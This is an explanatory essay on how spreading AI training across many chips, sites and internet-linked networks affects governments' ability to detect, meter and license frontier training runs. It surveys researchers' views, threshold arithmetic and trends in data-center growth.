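# Compute oversight when AI training grows by adding chips rather than by faster chips

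## How frontier models are trained on many chips, and what compute oversight tries to do

Compute oversight is the supervision of artificial intelligence through the computing power, or compute, that developers use to build it. It applies mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, because training one takes a great many specialized processors, called AI chips, running for weeks or months. Examples include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend line. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave the idea the form most people now discuss. They argued that anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but a chip is a physical object that only one user can run at full speed at a time.

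Developers can get more compute by using faster chips or more chips. Adding chips has led to campuses with hundreds of thousands of chips, training runs that span several campuses, and experiments that connect machines over the internet. This can make oversight easier or harder, depending on which arrangement a developer uses and what the overseer wants to know.

### Measuring a training run

A model consists largely of numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them step by step as the model processes data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at that rate for a week performs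 about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

For language models, a short formula estimates the total from the design alone:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center. The model makes a prediction for every token, which takes roughly two operations per parameter. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, which takes about four more. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, N includes only the active parameters.

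The formula omits some of the computation, mainly a part that grows with the length of the texts, but the difference is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

An outsider may know neither N nor D, but can still start from the hardware:

C = number of chips × running time × peak speed per chip × utilization

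Utilization is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. Erben and colleagues put it at 20 to 60 percent for language models, because chips spend time moving data through memory and waiting for earlier calculations to finish. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. In one worked example, the Commission assumes 50 percent utilization for a model trained with 370,000 hours of chip time on H100s, the Nvidia chip that followed the A100, and arrives at about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

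Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators because it does not require a developer to reveal its model design or dataset size. However, whoever does the calculation needs to know every chip that took part and for how long.

Researchers and regulators also disagree about what to include in the total. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, partly because later fine-tuning usually added only around 1 percent. That position was reasonable in 2024 but is hard to defend now. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but developers now also use a lot of compute for later stages and for generating artificial training data. The Commission's guidelines count most of this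 additional compute.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to the company's chief science officer, cited in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The largest may have taken more.

Stocks of chips also need a unit, because fleets mix many types of chip. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the world had about 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, drawing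 more than 10 gigawatts. The unit measures only speed, so 100,000 H100s in one data center count the same as 100,000 H100s that are each in a different building, even though only those in the data center could train a frontier model by ordinary methods.

### Why the chips have to talk to each other

One H100 at 40 percent utilization would need about 3,000 years to train Llama 3.1. Meta used 16,384 of them, which would take about ten weeks at the same utilization. A single H100 also has too little memory to train the model, however long it ran. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 810 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80, according to the reference table in *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, an online handbook. Training also requires storing several more numbers for each parameter.

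All these chips work on one model and must constantly exchange results. The amount they exchange depends on how the developer divides the work.

Data parallelism puts a copy of the model on each of several groups of chips. Each group processes a different share of the data and computes its own changes to the parameters. The groups then combine those changes so that the copies stay identical. In the standard version, they do this at every training step, and each exchange carries about as many numbers as the model has parameters.

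Tensor parallelism splits individual calculations across several chips. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying very large tables of numbers, layer after layer. Each chip takes a slice of a table and computes a partial result, which must be combined with the others' before the next calculation can begin. A large model has a hundred layers or more, so the chips exchange results hundreds of times per training step and sit idle whenever the links between them are slow.

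Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a consecutive block of layers, like stations on an assembly line. The groups only have to send each other the intermediate results at the boundaries between blocks. The last group sits idle until work reaches it, and the first sits idle at the end, so developers feed the data through in small batches to shorten these gaps.

Large runs usually combine all three kinds of parallelism. Tensor parallelism tolerates delay least, so it goes on the fastest links. Data parallelism is the easiest to run over long distances, and low-communication methods make even longer distances workable by letting the copies of the model train independently for longer between exchanges.

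### Up, out and across

Engineers use three terms for connecting chips over increasing distances. *Scale-up* joins the chips in one rack or pod with links so fast that the chips act almost as one processor. Tensor parallelism normally stays inside such a unit. *Scale-out* connects more of these units by a network across a hall or a whole campus. The largest known example in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and a power draw of about 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). Larger data centers have since overtaken it, and the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. *Scale-across* links several data centers so that they work on one training run.

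Electricity is the main reason to train a model at more than one site. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if past trends continue, the leading system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, more than any existing industrial site uses. They expect companies to respond by dividing training runs among several locations, which they call "decentralized training".

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policy debates confuse multi-site training with decentralized training. In multi-site training, a single company runs one job across several of its data centers, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5. In decentralized training, many independent parties contribute machines, usually over the internet, as they did for INTELLECT-1. Kryś and colleagues reserve the word "decentralized" for projects without any central coordinator, but they say no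 project had fully reached that point in 2025, so ownership of the machines is the more useful test for now. Ownership also matters more to an overseer, because a company with five campuses still has one address, one set of accounts and one management that can answer questions.

### Detecting, metering, licensing

"Monitoring compute" covers at least three different tasks, and an arrangement of chips that hinders one may not affect the others.

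Detection means learning that a training run exists, or that someone has the capacity for one. Capacity is easier to find. A satellite image can show a large data center, but not whether the machines inside are training a model, answering customers' questions or doing work unrelated to AI. Most AI compute is also used outside the companies best known for frontier models, with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together using only 20 to 30 percent of the global total in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

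Metering means measuring how much compute a run used. Erben and colleagues separate checking the figure a developer has declared from checking that it has no undeclared runs. Only the first check is metering, because finding undeclared runs is a detection problem. Metering can also cover all of a company's chips instead of a single run. Under the scheme in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), AI companies would regularly disclose what share of their compute goes to serving customers, to making models more capable and to other purposes, and an independent auditor would verify the figures.

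Licensing requires developers to get permission for a training run or to meet certain conditions. In the strict version, nobody may use more than a certain amount of compute without a license. Sastry and colleagues describe this as a prominent proposal and note the objections that it would shut out competitors and invite large firms to capture the regulator. In milder versions, a developer may train a model without permission but takes on duties once the model passes a legal compute threshold, which the EU's AI Act sets at 10²⁵ FLOP.

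If a developer reports its training run and opens its records, overseers don't need to detect the run, however many sites it uses. If the run is hidden, metering and licensing also fail, because overseers can't measure its compute or hold anyone to the license conditions.

### Four properties, and which of them need the chips close together

Sastry and colleagues base their case for compute oversight on four properties of compute: a concentrated supply chain, excludability, quantifiability and detectability. They present these as a set, but spreading chips out affects each one differently.

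The *supply chain* for advanced AI chips is concentrated regardless of where the chips end up. One company, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, makes most of them. It relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the data-center GPU design market when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A developer that scales out has to buy more chips from these few suppliers, which if anything makes it easier to oversee through the supply chain. Oversight limited to data-center AI chips would miss training on other hardware. Those chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips produced in 2022, and Sastry and colleagues saw no fundamental barrier to training on linked gaming GPUs, only a loss of performance, though they judged massively decentralized training of that kind technically infeasible in 2024.

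*Excludability* means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. This is true of each chip, however far it is from the others. But how easily a government can stop a training run depends on how many holders there are. It can stop a multi-site run by ordering one company to shut it down. In a peer-to-peer network, as Kryś and colleagues describe it, the remaining machines reorganize and carry on when some drop out, so a government would have to reach nearly all the owners.

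*Quantifiability* covers two measurements that Sastry and colleagues distinguish. The first is the capacity of a set of chips, which depends on their number and specifications, whether they are in one building or ten. The second is the compute that went into a particular model. This is harder to measure because someone has to establish which chips were used. A single cluster makes that easier because it tends to have one operator and one set of logs, but good records from several sites could serve the same purpose.

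*Detectability* is the property that depends on chips being close together. Sastry and colleagues attribute it to the size of the installations, which involve tens of thousands of chips, buildings as large as several football fields, construction costs of up to several billion dollars, and permits for land and power. In 2023, a cluster of 20,000 H100s already needed more than 25 megawatts. Large sites were also few, with an estimated 140 or so data centers worldwide above 100 megawatts that year. Even then, detection had gaps, because an owner could put a data center underground or inside another industrial facility.

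Sastry and colleagues warn in a footnote to their passage on detectability that decentralized training across many data centers might undermine it. A later chapter explains that better methods would let developers fit a run *of constant size* into several smaller sites. But frontier runs have not stayed at a constant size. If a run grows tenfold while its developer divides it among five campuses, each campus is twice as large as the original one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls physical detectability the founding premise of compute oversight and says it could erode within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. BlockTrain's developers hope for a change of this kind. Their paper, *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), cites the same four properties and presents their method, which breaks training into pieces small enough for consumer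 machines, as a direct attack on the bottleneck.

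## Four views on what adding chips does to oversight

Researchers disagree about how far this erosion will go, and some doubt that it affects the largest training runs. Some think oversight gets easier as developers add chips, because a bigger operation is harder to hide. Others think it gets harder, because the chips no longer have to be in one place. A third group thinks governments can cope with scattered chips if they keep track of the chips and the people who know how to use them, instead of looking for large buildings. Developers also need less compute every year to reach the same capability, so some critics expect a rule that counts operations to fail wherever the chips are.

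These positions overlap, and several writers hold two of them. Writers disagree partly because some think an overseer has to catch the largest training run in the world, while others think it has to catch any run big enough to produce a dangerous model.

### A bigger run is harder to hide

The case for easier oversight appears most directly in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, a 2025 article that relies on two compute governance researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz. It responds to a specific fear. Governments can easily keep track of campuses that draw several gigawatts, but if companies replace them with many smaller sites, governments might lose sight of who owns the chips. Heim and Pilz think people overstate this danger. Their reasoning, as the article reports it, comes to this:

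1. A frontier run takes so much compute that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers for one, even if they combine several locations.
2. Governments could follow these companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. Cloud companies already know who rents large amounts of compute, because they record their customers' usage and network traffic.
3. Each site in a split frontier run would still be too big to keep secret. If a developer did make the sites small enough, it would have to connect them with huge amounts of optical fiber, and governments could track that construction too.
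4. Future models will probably need about ten times as much compute, which will make all of this harder to conceal.

So a frontier developer can't escape notice just by spreading out its chips.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could build data centers near existing power plants that each have a few hundred megawatts to spare, and run them as one cluster. At 300 megawatts per site, a 10-gigawatt run would need more than thirty sites, each drawing as much power as xAI's Colossus did in March 2025. Dylan Patel, who founded the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, told an interviewer that Microsoft alone had signed fiber contracts worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. A company that wanted to hide such a network would need its contractors, utilities and chip suppliers to keep it secret.

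This argument is mainly about detection, and it is stronger for computing capacity than for training runs. It also applies to licensing, since a regulator can deal with a dozen companies far more easily than with thousands. It is less relevant to metering. Transformer suggests that cloud providers could share information so that nobody can split a run among several of them unnoticed, but governments would first have to set up such a program. Kryś and colleagues cite the lack of information sharing as one reason split runs are hard to detect.

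The article acknowledges that reinforcement learning could make split training runs harder to detect. In this later stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. The chips exchange updates less often than in pretraining, so developers could use smaller sites with weaker connections, which would remove two of the signs of a split run. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the effect was highly uncertain. It matters more now that later stages take up a larger share of training compute.

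The fourth premise holds only for the frontier. Suppose a rule covers every run above 10²⁶ FLOP. As chips get faster and cheaper, a run of that size needs fewer chips, less power and less money each year. Heim and Pilz have a good answer on whether OpenAI or Google could hide its next flagship model, but a weaker one for a less wealthy developer a few years behind.

### Scattered chips are harder to find and to stop

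According to Kryś and colleagues, low-communication training often cuts synchronization by a factor of about 500, which may be enough for it to run over ordinary internet connections. If developers no longer need one large cluster, more people can take part in training advanced models, developers can keep each site below a reporting level, and there may be no single owner whom a government can order to stop. This makes it harder to detect training, shut it down and enforce a compute threshold.

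They expect multi-site training to help the big companies get around energy limits and strengthen their lead. They worry more about decentralized training by many contributors. By the time they wrote in 2025, startups in that area had raised about $145 million in venture capital.

One concern Kryś and colleagues raise is *proliferation*, the spread of advanced capabilities to more people. Most people who want their own powerful model now download an open-weight one, meaning a model whose parameters the developer has published. If developers stop publishing them, people could turn to decentralized training instead, and contributors might even use consumer GPUs. Later training stages suit this approach especially well because the techniques work with limited communication between machines. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralized AI is good or bad overall, and suggest asking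 how much it adds to existing risk. If it stays well behind the frontier and society develops good enough defenses, governments may not need to intervene.

Their other main concern is *shutdown*. An open-weight model is already difficult to recall, but running one at scale costs more than most people can pay and takes specialized chips, most of which are in data centers, where a government can still intervene. A peer-to-peer network that both trains a model and runs it for users could remove this last point of control, because no single organization would be responsible for the network.

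Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made a related argument in autumn 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. He focused on know-your-customer rules, an idea borrowed from banking, which would require data centers to verify the identity of people who rent their machines. Checking every customer would be a huge burden, so the proposals of the time covered only the largest customers. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied its checks to customers who used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, which at first meant 10²⁶ FLOP.

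Ball pointed out that an evader can work out from such a rule exactly how much to rent. Someone who wants to use 10²⁶ FLOP can use 2.5 × 10²⁵ at each of four data centers. Researchers call this compute structuring. It affects metering as much as detection, because each provider would measure its own part correctly but nobody would add up the parts.

He admitted that this might never work in practice. In 2024 nobody knew whether a developer could split a run among data centers with different owners, how many sites it could use, how far apart they could be, or whether different types of chips could work together. He took the possibility seriously because nearly everyone in AI research would gain from solving these problems. Large companies want to combine their campuses, and universities and startups want to pool the few chips they have. US export controls give Chinese developers a further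 motive. He wrote that progress is usually a safe bet when a whole field wants it.

That is a reasonable guide to where the research effort will go, but not to what an evader will be able to do. Google needs methods that work between a few of its own large campuses with dedicated fiber. The same algorithms help someone hiding from a regulator, but that person's problem is much harder, because the methods have to work between many small sites, on whatever connections are available, without the cooperation of the cloud providers.

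Ball also draws different lessons from those of Kryś and colleagues, though their premises are similar. Kryś and colleagues want faster work on customer checks, workload monitoring and controls built into the chips, and say that export controls remain useful. Ball thinks policymakers should assume by default that they do not control AI. He fears that trying to control it will drive development underground, as happened in the war on drugs. He would rather policymakers built institutions that can keep order when powerful models are widespread.

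### Developers who want it to be hard to stop

Some people want training runs that no government or company can shut down. One is Alexander Long of Pluralis Research, a startup that develops decentralized training. In *Decentralized Training Looms* (July 2024), he described the aim as a publicly owned competitor to "the emerging oligopoly of foundation model providers".

His political premise is that only a few companies and governments will be able to afford frontier training, and that they will gain a great deal of power over everyone else. A second work by Long, *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), gives the example of AI tutors. Students will ask them about calculus, but also about contested subjects, such as whether oligopolies are bad. If most tutors run on a handful of models whose designs are secret, a few companies will influence how a generation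 sees the world. Long doesn't think open-weight models solve this, because no company can keep giving away something that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to make.

His economic premise is that a network can gather more compute than any company if it pays people to join. Volunteers aren't enough, since Folding@home, a project in which people lent their computers for protein research, peaked at 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in March 2020, less than a hundredth of the capacity Meta planned to buy in 2024 alone. Bitcoin pays its contributors, and its network drew an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, whereas Meta's planned 350,000 H100s would draw 0.24 gigawatts. Long accepts that decentralized training may be less efficient per watt, but he considers cost secondary if the network can train a larger model than anyone else.

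The Bitcoin comparison is weaker than it looks because Bitcoin mining involves no floating-point operations. The figure shows how much hardware a payment can attract, but it is little evidence of how much a network could use for training. The gap in power has also narrowed, since the world's AI chips drew more than 10 gigawatts by early 2026. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the same two precedents and forecasts that internet-based networks are unlikely to reach frontier amounts of compute this decade.

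Long proposes compensating contributors with partial ownership of the model. They would receive credentials in proportion to the compute they supplied, which they could use to run the model or sell access to it. Each participant would hold only pieces of the model. Extracting a complete copy from the network would have to require more compute than training the model from scratch. Otherwise, someone could copy the finished model, run it more cheaply in a data center and leave the contributors with nothing.

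Long thinks this arrangement would be safer overall than the present one. Outsiders would know what data and methods went into the model, so hidden flaws or deliberate sabotage would be easier to find. Nobody could remove the model's safeguards on their own, whereas anyone can remove them from a downloaded open-weight model. Companies would have less reason to race each other if they could get a better model by cooperating. Smaller countries could own part of a frontier model and have a say in its design. Much of this depends on nobody being able to extract the model, and in 2024 he left the technical details of preventing extraction to later work.

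He also acknowledges what he considers the greatest danger, which he calls the "No-Off Problem". A few people can stop a model in a data center by cutting the power, but a model spread across a network keeps running as long as enough participants stay online to hold all its pieces. If the model earns money, they have a reason to stay, and a persuasive model might recruit more of them.

Long suggests one emergency measure: opponents of a run could join the network and repeatedly send it false results until training failed. This would be expensive, since participants might have to put down a deposit that they lose if caught cheating. It also only works if the network checks contributions imperfectly. A network that could verify all work cheaply would be both a better business and immune to this attack, so governments might have to cut the communication lines to stop a run.

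Jake Brukhman describes the same property as a selling point in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Fair Observer, 2026). He writes that a rival or a government can outspend, sanction or seize a data center, but not a network of millions of laptops, phones and servers. Brukhman runs CoinFund, an investment firm with holdings in decentralized AI companies, so he has a financial interest in the claim. His article still shows that at least some backers of these networks count resistance to state control as an advantage, so a regulator shouldn't assume that all of them would cooperate.

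Kryś and colleagues, who have no such stake, make a milder case for decentralization. They say that cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and countries from economic and political disempowerment. They also see a privacy benefit. Private data, including conversations, car readings and security camera recordings, far exceeds the public data that developers mostly use now, but its owners are reluctant to hand it over. With decentralized training, they could keep the data on their own machines and send out only what the model learned from it. Countries could also work together on a model this way without their citizens' data crossing a border.

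Many of these benefits may not require frontier-scale training. Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen interviewed 36 people who build or study alternatives to concentrated AI for a 2026 report by the Decentralization Research Center. They found working systems everywhere except in chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training, and concluded that the alternatives don't depend on matching the frontier. If they are right, a government could strictly supervise the largest training runs and still leave room for most of what decentralization's supporters want.

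### Following chips and people instead of buildings

Splitting up a run changes where the chips are, but the developer still needs just as many of them, or somewhat more to make up for lost efficiency. Kryś and colleagues make this point when they defend export controls. People who think oversight can survive build on it, arguing that an overseer who knows where the chips and the experts are doesn't need to find a giant building. The chip supply chain is concentrated, so an overseer can follow new chips from the start. Relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so a secret project would have trouble hiring them without anyone noticing.

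The most detailed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organization in Berkeley. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

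Limiting cluster size isn't enough for the treaty to work. At 40 percent utilization, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Twenty such groups, each legal, could do it in three months if their owner linked them without losing efficiency. The hardware would cost about $10 million. So the treaty also relies on finding existing chips and ensuring that new ones go only to monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because the chips are expensive and specialized and frontier development takes thousands of them. They list many ways to find chips, from supply chain records to whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise proposes that key companies in the chip supply chain register their production facilities with a central verifier. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* assumes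 that developers may arrange their hardware to avoid registration and looks for countermeasures.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a later paper from the same institute, considers what to do if distributed training improves. Governments could limit how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, since large models need a lot of it. They could also lower the permitted cluster size, though this would require more intrusive inspections. Internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled evader might disguise it, and intelligence agencies could search for hidden projects. Barnett would also restrict research on distributed training.

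This approach covers all three tasks. It first detects capacity by finding the chips and bringing them into monitored facilities, where metering and licensing then take place. The approach depends on how complete that first step is, and its weak point is chips that buyers already own, which Barnett thinks will be considerably harder to track than new ones. Smugglers leave no formal records, armed forces may refuse to admit inspectors, and countries that expect a ban may stockpile chips beforehand.

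He also warns that the number of missing chips matters more than the percentage. A registry that covered 99 percent of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents would miss 150,000, about nine times as many chips as Meta used for Llama 3.1. The missing chips would probably belong to many owners, which would make them less useful, but better methods for training over slow links would reduce that protection.

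Tracking researchers also works only for a limited time, because a secret project no longer has to recruit many experts if AI systems can do AI research. AI already does a growing share of the research at the leading companies, so the premise that a secret project needs many experts is weaker today than when Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025.

Few governments would accept all of these measures for ordinary regulation. Barnett notes that comprehensive monitoring may be unnecessary for regulatory systems based on legal liability, or on companies reporting the results of their own safety frameworks. His measures are for governments that want to be sure nobody is cheating, and a regulator that mainly wants honest companies to declare their training runs can do without most of them.

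### Counting operations fails wherever the chips are

The last position concerns licensing. An overseer might find every data center and measure every run perfectly, and the rules could still miss dangerous models. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Legal thresholds count training operations because they are a rough guide to what a model can do.
2. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Estimates that Barnett collects put the reduction at between 3 and 60 times per year.
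3. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training total.
4. A fixed threshold therefore misses more capable models every year. Lowering it brings in more and more developers.

On this view, a rule based on the number of operations soon stops separating dangerous models from harmless ones, and spreading the chips across fifty campuses instead of one makes little difference.

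A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the slow end of that range, or in seven months at the fast end. A tenfold reduction helps someone avoid attention as much as dividing the run among ten sites does, without slow links or lost efficiency. That is the best reason to treat the layout of the chips as secondary.

Ball described a dilemma for regulators before he turned to decentralized training. Compute gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold eventually covers startups and has to be raised. But models also become more efficient, so a higher threshold exempts models as capable as those the old one covered. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had 1.8 trillion parameters by his account. Eighteen months later, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on important benchmarks. He also thought that OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasoned at length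 before answering, would probably have fallen outside SB 1047, even though legislators had written the bill to cover the next generation of frontier models.

*Beyond Training* (2026) develops the point about reasoning time, treating heavy use of compute after training as a separate loophole because the developer reaches frontier capability without using more compute for training. Regulators might respond by watching for systems that use unusually large amounts of compute to answer questions, but this check would also weaken over time, because better algorithms reduce that amount too.

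The debate intensified when Anthropic disclosed how little compute most of its 2026 models took. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure very bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such plan had assumed that researchers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. Some people in the industry are already considering measures other than compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) weighs a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist to set limits partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text.

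Restricting compute may not slow algorithmic progress much either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight caps would slow it dramatically, and recommends combining caps with other measures, such as legal restrictions. This is also why the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose restricts research as well as chips. Barnett accepts that compute oversight would probably become infeasible if progress continued unchecked, for instance once someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer GPU, and he sees that as a reason to act early.

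Defenders of thresholds reply that nobody has a better trigger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that capability tests can't reveal dangers that nobody has thought to test for. It favors compute as a practical stand-in, with a threshold that regulators could revise quickly, using capability tests to set it. That could work if the slower estimates of progress are right, but if the required compute falls by a factor of 60 in a year, even an annual revision would come too late.

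A second reply is that better algorithms help everyone, and whoever has the most chips can do the most with them. Long reasoning also takes chips, and Barnett points out that dangerous amounts of it may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. So a count of operations or chips may still show who is likely to have the most capable models, even after it stops showing which models are safe to ignore.

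### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement comes down to questions of fact:

- How much of the growth in training compute comes from adding chips, and how much from making each chip faster?
- How much efficiency does a developer lose when the chips in a run are far apart, and how much smaller is the loss in reinforcement learning?
- How large are the models that companies have trained across several sites and that networks of contributors have trained over the internet, and how fast is each kind of training growing?
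- How small does a data center have to be before satellite images, power records and construction permits no longer give it away?
- Would cloud providers notice if a customer divided one run among several of them?
- How fast is the compute needed for a dangerous capability falling, and how much can a developer gain by using more compute after training?
- Can manufacturers build meters and limits into chips that a determined owner can't disable?
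- How many advanced chips are already missing from any government's records, and how likely is it that someone involved in a hidden run would report it?

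## Whether growth comes from more chips or from faster ones

The largest AI computing systems have grown about equally by adding chips and by using faster ones. Pilz and colleagues fitted trends to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up between 2019 and early 2025. Total speed grew 2.5 times a year, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6 times a year. In January 2019 the system with the most chips was Summit, a US government supercomputer with 27,648 of them. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000.

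The idea that AI grows by adding chips is about half right, and even that estimate is somewhat imprecise because a "chip" is whatever the manufacturer puts in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H100, joins two large pieces of silicon into one processor, as Epoch AI explains in a comparison of Nvidia and Huawei. This counts as a faster chip in the statistics, although much of the gain comes from using more silicon. TSMC plans to expand its packages from 5.5 times the area of the largest single piece of silicon in 2026 to 14 times by 2028, so chip counts will become less informative.

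Electricity is a more useful measure for an overseer, who can't count chips from outside a site but can often estimate its power supply. In the same data, the power needs of the leading systems doubled every year, while computation per watt improved only 1.34-fold a year. Power grew faster than the number of chips because the power drawn by each new chip rose by roughly a quarter a year. Growth rates multiply, so each factor's share of the growth is a ratio of logarithms. A doubling of power accounts for ln 2.0 / ln 2.5, or about 76 percent, of a 2.5-fold rise in speed, while the increase in the number of chips accounts for half.

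Developers also ran their chips for longer, which requires no change to a site. The duration of the largest training runs grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, which accounts for nearly a quarter of the 4.2-fold annual growth in their training compute.

Pilz and colleagues counted only systems on a single campus, so their data would understate the computing capacity of a company that grew by linking campuses. They also estimate that their data cover 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs.

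### The record sites since 2024

Growth at the largest sites has been faster since then. The seven-month doubling of the single-site record for computing capacity works out at 3.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI. The record for power has doubled about every ten months, or 2.3 times a year, in a separate analysis that Epoch AI published in September 2026. The same arithmetic gives

ln 2.3 / ln 3.3 ≈ 0.83 / 1.19 ≈ 0.70

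Roughly 70 percent of the growth in computing capacity therefore came with greater power use. The rest came from more computation per watt, which grew by a factor of about 1.4 each year.

The 30 percent figure depends largely on Epoch AI's shaky assumptions about the chips. Epoch AI mostly estimates computing capacity instead of measuring it directly. It estimates a site's power from satellite images, permits and company statements, then multiplies by the efficiency of the chips the company probably uses.

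Two sites allow a check because their owner has disclosed the types and numbers of their chips. Colossus had 200,000 H100-equivalents and 278 megawatts in February 2025. Its successor, Colossus 2, had about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts by late November 2026, which made it the largest known AI data center on both measures, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 therefore had 7.4 times the computing capacity of Colossus with 4.5 times the power, which puts the share at 75 percent.

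The trends are also short, with ten records for computing capacity and six for power, and the two records sometimes belong to different sites. The 90 percent confidence interval for growth in power is 1.9 to 2.7 times a year. If computing capacity grew 3.3 times a year, the share of that growth that came with more power could be from 54 to 83 percent. The 3.3 figure is also uncertain, and ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 when Epoch AI varied its estimates to allow for errors.

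Power use grows faster than the number of chips because each new chip draws more power than its predecessor. Direct counts of chips are rare, but one exists for Google's TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 65 percent more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the combined computing capacity of those shipments doubled. The increase in the number of chips accounts for 72 percent of that growth. This is limited evidence, from one supplier in one quarter, but it suggests that adding chips still contributes at least as much to growth as it did before 2025.

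The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. That is slower than the best estimate of growth at the largest site, though the margins of error are wide enough that the two may be growing at the same rate. Either way, companies have so far put many of their extra chips into a few very large sites, which are the easiest for an overseer to find. The size of a site is only an upper limit on the size of a training run there. Until 2025, the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the speed that the largest known training runs needed.

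This may change around 2028. The three record-breaking sites that Epoch AI expects that year would each have only about half the power that the trend predicts. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown, because construction plans change and its list may be missing some large projects. If single sites do fall behind the trend, developers who want the same growth will have to get it from better chips or from more sites. Better chips could also supply more of the growth. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt, far above the usual yearly improvement. If the gain in training runs is anywhere near that large, computing capacity could grow for a while with much less additional power.

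### Huawei's large pods

The clearest example of weak chips leading companies to use more of them is in China. Chinese manufacturers can't make transistors as small as TSMC's, partly because of US export controls. Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300, a current chip, is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 in the 4-bit format that both support.

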